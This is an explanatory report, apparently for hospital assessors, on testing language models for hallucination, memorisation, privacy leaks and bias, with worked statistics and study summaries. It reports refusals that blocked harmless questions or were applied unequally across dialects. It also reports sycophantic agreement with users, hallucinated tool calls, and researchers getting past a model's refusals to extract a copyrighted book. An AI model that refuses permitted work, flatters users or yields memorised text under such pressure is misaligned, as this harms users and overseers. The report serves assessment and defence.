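Average accuracy is a poor summary of such a test. Suppose a method flags 50 of 1,000 training records and 10 of 1,000 comparable records from outside the training data. Its accuracy is (50 + 990)/2,000, or 52%, barely better than guessing, yet 50 of its 60 flags are correct. Researchers usually report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, which here is 5% at 1%.

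Those flags are less reliable when members are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, the same method would flag about 5 members and 99 others. If the comparison records are newer than the training records, the method may only be detecting the difference in dates.

For retrieved files, the tester should report the share of unauthorised requests that succeed, along with the number of patients exposed.

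### Sampling error

A test with no leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model leaks nothing in 300 trials, its true leak rate could still be about 1%. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a leak, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 leak-free trials. In a hospital where 1,000 requests a month touch on somebody else's record, a 1% rate would mean about ten leaks a month.

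The trials must also be different enough to count separately. Testing 300 rewordings of one request about one patient's file provides little evidence about other files. Artificial Analysis has a milder form of this problem with GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents. It runs each of the 100 tasks five times, for 500 results. The repetition reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers, but the test still covers only 100 tasks.

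For a rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), provided p is well away from zero. AA-Omniscience runs each of its 3,000 questions once, so Carbon's accuracy of 58% has a margin of about 1.8 points. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% covers only the 42% of questions it did not get right, so n is about 1,260 and the margin is about 1.7 points. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% has a margin of about 1 point. The gap between the two models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though a gap of one point could be.

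An assessor who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. With 20 unrelated pairs of groups and no real bias, on average one pair will cross the usual 5% significance threshold. The assessor should repeat the test for that pair on new records before drawing a conclusion.

### Automated judges

Testers seldom have time to read thousands of answers, so they often ask another language model to grade them. Its mistakes matter most when the risk is rare. Suppose 2% of summaries contain an unsupported statement, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of good summaries. The measured rate will be

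0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.047

or more than twice the true rate. If clinicians grade a random sample as well, the tester can estimate the judge's detection rate s and false-alarm rate f, then correct the measured rate q with (q − f)/(s − f). In this example, (0.047 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) brings the estimate back to about 2%. The correction is only as good as the clinicians' sample, and it can fail if the judge makes different mistakes on different models' answers.

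Two judges can flag the same number of summaries but disagree about most of the ones they flag. Suppose each flags 50 of 1,000 summaries, but only 20 of those are the same. The judges agree on 94% of all summaries, mainly because both pass 920 of them. Of the 80 that at least one judge flags, they agree on only a quarter. A clinician should read all 80, plus a random sample of the 920, since two models may miss the same mistake.

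A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. To reduce this bias in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses a panel with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one judge decides each verdict, and the same judge grades a given rubric check for every model tested. This spreads the bias across the test, but it can't correct a bad verdict as a majority vote might.

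AA-Omniscience relies on a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Comparing a short answer with a known correct one leaves less room for favouritism than judging an essay, but Kalai and colleagues caution that language-model graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Evaluators should record the grader's name and version with the score. Artificial Analysis warns that its GDP.pdf results are not directly comparable with those of Surge AI, which created the test, because the two firms use different graders and give models the documents in different forms.

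Tests that need no such judge are better where possible. A program can compare two referral decisions or search an answer for a planted patient number.

### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if the model has trained on its questions or answers. A high score may then reflect memory of the test, and the model may do worse on new material. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published. In its broader Intelligence Index, tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the total, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

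At the launch of version 1.1, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows mainly that the two sets are about equally hard, because models had had little chance to train on the new public questions. If a later model does much better on the public questions than the private ones, contamination is a likely cause.

A hospital can write its own test questions from invented records and keep the questions unpublished. It should also check the host's data retention terms before testing, because if the host stores prompts and trains on them, the first round of testing could contaminate the next.

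### Refusals counted as safety

Some safety scores rise when a model refuses to answer. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compares nine models using an index that combines how often they refuse harmful prompts with how often their responses are defective. Refusal is a reasonable goal for harmful prompts, but most questions to a hospital assistant are legitimate.

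A configuration that refuses many questions can have a lower error rate across all questions and still be less reliable when it answers. Suppose one configuration refuses 500 of 1,000 legitimate questions and gets 10 of the rest wrong, while another answers all 1,000 and gets 15 wrong. The first has a lower error rate across all questions (1% versus 1.5%) but a higher one among the questions it answers (2% versus 1.5%). Staff must also look up the 500 questions it refused.

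The tester should record refusals separately from abstentions, and note whether the model or an outside filter produced each refusal. If a filter stops 200 of 300 attempts to obtain private data and 5 of the other 100 succeed, the system leaks in 1.7% of attempts, but the model leaks in 5% of those that reach it. The second figure is a better estimate of how often the system might leak if someone switched the filter off.

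Paired bias tests should compare refusals as well as answers. An assistant might explain a prescription when a patient asks in standard English, but refuse and suggest calling a doctor when a patient asks the same question in dialect. A tester who discards every pair containing a refusal would miss this difference.

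## What pretraining settles

Pretraining uses the vast majority of a model's training data. The resulting base model has learned facts, some passages it can reproduce, and associations between words, including words for groups of people. How often something occurs in the data affects the risks from all three. A base model tends to invent details when the correct ones appeared once or never in the data, and it can reproduce text that appeared many times.

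### Why base models state falsehoods

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can do this well and still generate errors, even if the text contains none. Their proof compares generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Divide all plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The base model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its generation error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. To test judgement, draw half the items from the training distribution, where by assumption everything is valid, and half at random from E. The base model acts as judge by accepting x if p̂(x) exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Its misclassification rate on this test is err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then

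err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to everything it accepts and the probability the training distribution gives to the same statements. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, the model could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

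A numerical example shows why the bound holds. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training text. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must then be statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, so errors must make up the rest of that 20%. The model therefore errs at least 30% of the time, minus the corrections. The judge's error rate is (10% + 20%)/2 = 15%, which is half of that 30%.

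Birthdays are a hard case because nothing about a name reveals the date. A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". What matters is how often the model will face a person whose birthday it has never seen. Alan Turing's estimate of this is the singleton rate, sr, the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once. If a fifth of the statements so far concerned people who appeared nowhere else, about a fifth of the next statements will probably concern new people. With N training statements, the following bound holds with at least 99% probability:

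err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For sr = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or an error rate of at least 18%. With a million statements, the lower bound drops to about 8%, so the paper's rounded figure of "at least 20%" is best suited to very large collections. The bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% for 100 million statements.

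The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who are mentioned only once, which can differ greatly from the share of people mentioned only once. If 100 statements mention one celebrity 80 times and 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The error rate applies when users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will get more false answers.

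A model can escape the bound if it is poorly calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question makes no errors, but its δ is large because its training text usually gives the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and GPT-4 became less calibrated during reinforcement learning.

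*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that recur, such as references to published articles, which many web pages usually list, or to get arithmetic wrong. Models have made both kinds of mistake, so there must be other causes, such as limited capacity or errors in the training text. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one.

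The birthday bound also assumes that the model must answer from its training. Kalai and colleagues state that their general analysis applies to search-and-retrieval models too, but when a retrieved document contains the date, valid answers are easy to recognise, so err_iiv can be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala see a statistical reason to consult a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training data.

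An assessor should group factual test questions by how often the answer is likely to appear in public text, and report the results for each group separately. A hospital's AI model that gives the correct dose of a common painkiller may still make up a dose for a drug that treats a few hundred people.

### Repetition and memorisation

Repetition in the training data helps a model learn facts, but it also helps the model memorize personal details such as telephone numbers. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Hubble* by adding book passages, test questions and invented biographies to the text used to pretrain models. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main comparison covered models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

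For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography in the training data were enough for an attacker who already knew most of the details to recover a missing one almost perfectly. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The larger models memorised text after fewer copies. Training on more text weakened memorisation if the number of copies stayed the same, but this helps developers little if the extra text contains more copies of the same details.

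Timing also affected memorisation. When Wei and colleagues put all the added text in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised it. Putting it all in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading it evenly throughout training. They recommend that developers place sensitive data early, but developers can do this only if they know which data are sensitive. Wei and colleagues tested timing only on 1-billion-parameter models.

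A model can store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorizing the strings. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

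At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much. The model therefore cannot have stored most of its text word for word. It still has room for a lot of personal data, because 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 800 million random ten-digit telephone numbers at about 33 bits each.

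The capacity figure is extrapolated from models trained on random strings, with at most about 7 million parameters, and it depends on what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels.

Average extraction rates can hide large differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, this probability reached their threshold of 0.1% for only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet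 the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much three models trained on Books3 could reproduce of two other books at higher thresholds.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% probability | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
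| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Commercial products can leak books as well. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract eleven books still in copyright from four products in August and September 2025. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. But for the first *Harry Potter* book, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between products, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and all four companies have since released newer models.

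Measured rates for personal data are much lower. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested older multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that came before each item in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of telephone numbers. In most of these successes, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number one digit away from the telephone number. Without such clues, the rate fell to nearly zero.

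*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, used 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header and obtained 374 real email addresses from GPT-J-6B, another older model. The addresses came from the Enron emails in its training data, and the model probably produced them because many recur across thousands of messages. Luo and colleagues report a share of known records, whereas 374 is the total from all 5,000 prompts. Neither result gives a rate for a current model, so an assessor needs to run both kinds of test.

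### How the choice of text affects bias

Stereotypes that are common in the training text help a model predict that text. If 90% of the sentences that reveal a surgeon's gender are about men, a calibrated base model that continues a story about a surgeon will make the surgeon a man about 90% of the time. Removing false statements from the text would not change this, because all of those sentences may be true.

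A developer can shift that percentage by sampling some sources more often, without editing any text. If 95% of surgeons are men in one source and 60% in another, an equal mix gives 77.5%. Sampling the first source four times as often gives 88%.

Experiments that change only the training text are better evidence of the data's effect than comparisons between finished models, which usually also differ in size and post-training. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and forum posts from the political left or right. The models' answers to political questions tended to move towards the politics of the added text. After further training to detect hate speech, the left-leaning versions were better at spotting attacks on minorities such as Black people, and the right-leaning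 versions at spotting attacks on white people and men. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed much of this difference.

Filters also change whose writing a model learns from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a web collection whose makers dropped any page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of documents automatically classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. A model trained on less text in a dialect may interpret that dialect less accurately.

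Removing offensive text also has drawbacks. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it, but worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data and found that the resulting models were easier to steer away from toxic output afterwards. A developer's statement that it filtered harmful text is therefore weak evidence about bias in the finished product.

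The mix of languages in a corpus can also affect how often a model hallucinates. If the corpus contains little medical text in Spanish, more medical facts will appear once or never in that language. The model may then hallucinate more often for Spanish speakers, unless it carries the facts over from English. An assessor should run the hallucination tests in every language and dialect that patients use.

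### Deduplication and filtering

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is the best-supported way to reduce memorisation. *Merlin* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeated passages reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Duplicates made up 6.7% of C4 and 18.6% of RealNews, a news collection. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes another 2022 experiment in which privacy attacks were much less successful after models were retrained on deduplicated text. Because the researchers changed the training data directly, this is good evidence that repetition causes the leaks.

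Removing exact copies from the training data leaves reworded ones. According to *Merlin*, near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact duplicates. In the Hubble experiments, it was easier to get biographical details using only a person's name from the 8-billion-parameter model that saw many paraphrases of a biography than from the model that saw exact copies. An assessor should therefore ask whether a developer also removed near-duplicates.

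Deduplication also saves computing power. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. Repeating documents a moderate number of times did the most damage. In the worst case, a model with 344 million parameters predicted new text only as well as one trained without repetition with 67% of the computing power. It is uncertain how much computing power repetition would waste in much larger models.

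Deduplication may reduce accuracy, since a fact that loses its duplicates may become a singleton, appearing only once in the training data. Developers also repeat text on purpose. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the training mixture for Google's VaultGemma could include a document from a favoured source up to seven times. So even if a developer says it deduplicated its sources, the model may have been trained on some documents more than once.

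Filters remove only the personal data they detect. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for Gemma 2, yet Sinha and colleagues found some memorisation in every Gemma model that Google had trained without a formal privacy method.

### Differentially private pretraining

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the model. At each training step, the algorithm calculates the change to the weights that each example calls for, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. For any outcome, such as a model that reproduces a certain address, the guarantee is

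P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without it) + d

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and d is a tiny allowance for failure. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, has an ε of at most 2 and a d of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including a given example in training can raise the chance of an outcome from 1% to at most about 7.4%.

One example here means a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If someone's address appears in seven sequences, the guaranteed limit loosens to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is no useful protection. Despite this weak worst-case limit, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation when they tested about a million training passages.

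But this caused a large loss of knowledge. The table adds results from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
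| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Supported claims, AI articles | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

On science, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which predates all of the articles. The comparison with Gemma 3 is imperfect because it and VaultGemma trained on different data. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma and also scored higher, at 50.3% on science, but it has about twice as many parameters. Because VaultGemma scored lower in both comparisons, private training probably caused much of the gap.

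Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models tend to invent the facts they failed to learn instead of leaving them out. In private fine-tuning, the noise added for privacy also spreads probability over more possible next words. They separately trained small models from scratch on invented facts. With very weak privacy (ε = 1,311), a fact had to appear 30 times in each of 15 passes through the data before the model learned it. With stronger privacy, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 appearances per pass. A large pretraining run can average out more of the noise, so these thresholds do not apply directly to a model like VaultGemma.

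Private training may also be unfair to small groups, because it suppresses whatever is rare. *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced the accuracy of older classifiers most for under-represented groups. An assessor should therefore repeat the hallucination and bias tests on a privately trained model, even if its privacy guarantee is strong.

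The noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computing power, according to *VaultGemma*, Google Research's announcement of the model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. A hospital that wants a strong current model will probably have to choose one without this guarantee. Even with VaultGemma, the guarantee would not cover patient records the hospital later used for fine-tuning.

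### When the training data are undisclosed

An assessor can sometimes extract a text from a model and so show that the model trained on it. Cooper and colleagues checked this method on cases where memorisation was impossible. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. They also tested older books on Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage reached the 0.1% threshold. Distinctive passages did reach it in DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, so Cooper and colleagues concluded that these models had very likely trained on at least parts of the books. The method cannot show which website or collection a passage came from.

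The same comparison works for personal data. The assessor can ask volunteers for details that were online before the model's training cutoff and similar details that appeared only afterwards. If the model completes the older details more often, it has probably memorised some of them. The prompts should not contain the answer or make it easy to guess. For example, a person's name makes their work email address easy to guess if the employer builds every address from staff names.

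A failed extraction attempt is much weaker evidence. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, had to get past refusals before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly a whole book. Membership inference is unlikely to settle the matter either. Morris and colleagues predict that it will be unreliable for the average item in most modern models' training data, though it worked better in the Hubble models when the data contained many copies of an item. Unless the developer documents otherwise, an assessor should assume that a model trained on web text has seen personal details that were widely available online. Whether weights that store such details count as personal data is a separate legal question.

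Larger models memorise more, so it is useful to know a model's size, but some developers keep it secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce. Such an estimate can only be rough, because measured storage capacity ranges from 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter depending on the test.

It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether a bias came from pretraining or later training. If the developer has published the base model, an assessor can compare how strongly the base and post-trained models favour a stereotyped continuation over the opposite one. A difference points to post-training, while a similar result suggests that the bias was already there after pretraining.

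## Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

A base model has already learned most of its facts when a developer begins post-training. Post-training mainly changes which of the possible answers the model gives. The best way to see its effect on risk is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, because the two share the same pretraining. In such comparisons, post-training usually makes the model more accurate and less openly offensive, but also makes its confidence less reliable.

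### Calibration before and after post-training

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping answers with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in that answer.

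As with the δ in the bound for base models, pretraining tends to keep this kind of miscalibration small. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answers 70% confidence, but only 60% of them are right. Counting only whether the favourite is right, the average loss (the penalty that pretraining minimises) is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They also argue, with partial proofs, that pretraining makes these adjustments when the model can predict its likely answers from the question alone.

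Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to maximise its average reward. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and these are also the answers' chances of being right. If a right answer earns one point, the model averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points. Always answering A would average 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving A every time, so it appears 100% confident in an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right.

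Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison, Mistral 7B was still fairly well calibrated after supervised instruction tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. It became much less so after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

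Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b, and N is the total. An ECE of 10 points means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

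| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

The average ECE rose by 15.8 points. Post-training added 13.1 of these, and the chat template (the markers that lay out text as a conversation) added the rest. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found larger increases on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, where the ECE of Gemma 3 27B rose from 4 to 48 points while its accuracy fell slightly.

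A less calibrated model may still state fewer falsehoods, as the accuracy gains show, but staff who use its confidence to decide which answers to check could miss errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a simple way to partly reduce overconfidence. Models were 16 to 27 points more confident, depending on the method, in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A hospital that displays confidence scores could therefore resubmit each answer as if a user had written it and ask the model how likely it is to be right. The hospital would still need to compare the scores with actual accuracy.

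### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

Training that scores only accuracy rewards guessing, just as accuracy benchmarks do. Kalai and colleagues show how much abstention can vary between models with similar knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Their hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions) were therefore about 99% and 33%, but a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. The two models may differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which training step made the difference.

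Developers can also reward abstention directly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a* points, then answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different values of this reward. Moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Setting *a* at 0.9 would be risky, because the model would then score higher on average by abstaining on questions it could get right 85% of the time.

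Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a model never says "I don't know" during training, it never earns the reward for abstaining. The same paper found that first training the model on examples of abstention can help, if the developer does it carefully.

Long answers are harder to reward because a model can avoid errors by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Meta, 2025) found that rewarding factual accuracy alone led to less detailed or less relevant answers. Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance together reduced hallucination by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks and made answers 23% more detailed.

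### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers often train them by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. How this affects their answers to factual questions depends on the rest of their training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from, or the closest available version. The table shows some results.

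| Training | Starting model → reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
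| Worked examples only (distillation) | Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models that had both kinds of training gained accuracy on both tests, although one of these comparisons was only between the same model with reasoning on and off. Models with just one kind mostly lost accuracy. Some kept repeating a flawed line of reasoning, or gave a final answer that did not follow from their own steps. Yao and colleagues describe the losses as more hallucination, but accuracy also falls when a model abstains, so an assessor would need separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions to tell which occurred.

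Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalise false steps that lead to a correct one. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models and found that such training tended to increase false statements in the reasoning. It proposes also rewarding the factual accuracy of each step. False statements in the reasoning matter to a hospital if clinicians read it to check a conclusion.

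Training on mathematics can also affect unrelated behaviour. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which models were given requests that none of their available tools could handle. The right response was to decline, as a hospital assistant should when asked for a laboratory result without access to the laboratory system. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, made the models more likely to hallucinate a tool call. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly, and DPO reduced the problem but made the models less useful.

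Together with Meta's results, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can raise or lower hallucination depending on what it rewards, so the label "reasoning model" is a poor guide to a model's risk of hallucination.

### Stereotypes and unequal treatment

In preference training, a rater usually compares answers to one prompt. The rater can mark down an insulting sentence, but a rater who sees an assistant recommend routine follow-up for a patient can't tell whether it would have recommended urgent follow-up if the patient had a different surname. Preference training is therefore better suited to removing openly stated stereotypes than to removing unequal treatment.

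In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that older models, up to GPT-4, judged speakers of African American English more negatively than speakers of standard American English, for example by matching them with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback reduced openly stated racial stereotypes but not these hidden ones.

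*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. The explicit test measured how often the model accepted statements linking a racial group to negative concepts, so the ideal score was near 0%. In the implicit test, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with negative words, so an unbiased model would choose "black" about half the time.

| Test | Base | Post-trained | Unbiased score |
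|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

The paper's explanation is that post-training made the model less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as referring to race, so it did not apply the restraint it had learned. Consistent with this, the implicit score fell to 38.5% when the prompts included names associated with race. A word-pairing test may therefore exaggerate the bias in decisions about named patients, or miss bias that dialect triggers. An assessor should run the paired tests with names and with dialect, and report the results separately.

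Bai and colleagues (2025) also found widespread implicit bias in models that passed explicit bias tests, using a method adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) extends the comparison to seven kinds of task and nine kinds of group difference, including caste, language and region. It also cites evidence that safety training protects some groups better than others, so a good result on race doesn't show that a model would do well on caste.

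### Agreement with the user and political lean

Preference training can turn a slight tendency among raters into a strong habit. Developers often fit a reward model to raters' choices using the formula

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r is the reward for each answer and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for propensities. Suppose that, between two equally accurate answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The agreeable answer then gets a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

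In the standard form of preference training, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.41/β), where β limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that agreed with the user half the time before training would then agree about 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction. Preference training can also make confident wording more likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

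Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with users sycophancy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that preference training can make a model adjust its confidence to match a user's beliefs. The model may then confirm a wrong dose that a nurse suggests. To measure this, a tester can ask each question in three separate conversations, suggesting the right answer in one, a wrong answer in another and no answer in the third, and count how often the model changes its answer to match the suggestion.

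If raters slightly prefer answers that fit their political views, those views can enter a model in the same way. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared older models' answers with US opinion polls. They found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people than its base models were. This could affect how a hospital's assistant discusses abortion or assisted dying.

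### Memorised text behind refusals

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline requests for private details, but it can do so without removing those details from the weights. Other memorized text can remain too, such as the *Harry Potter* book that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

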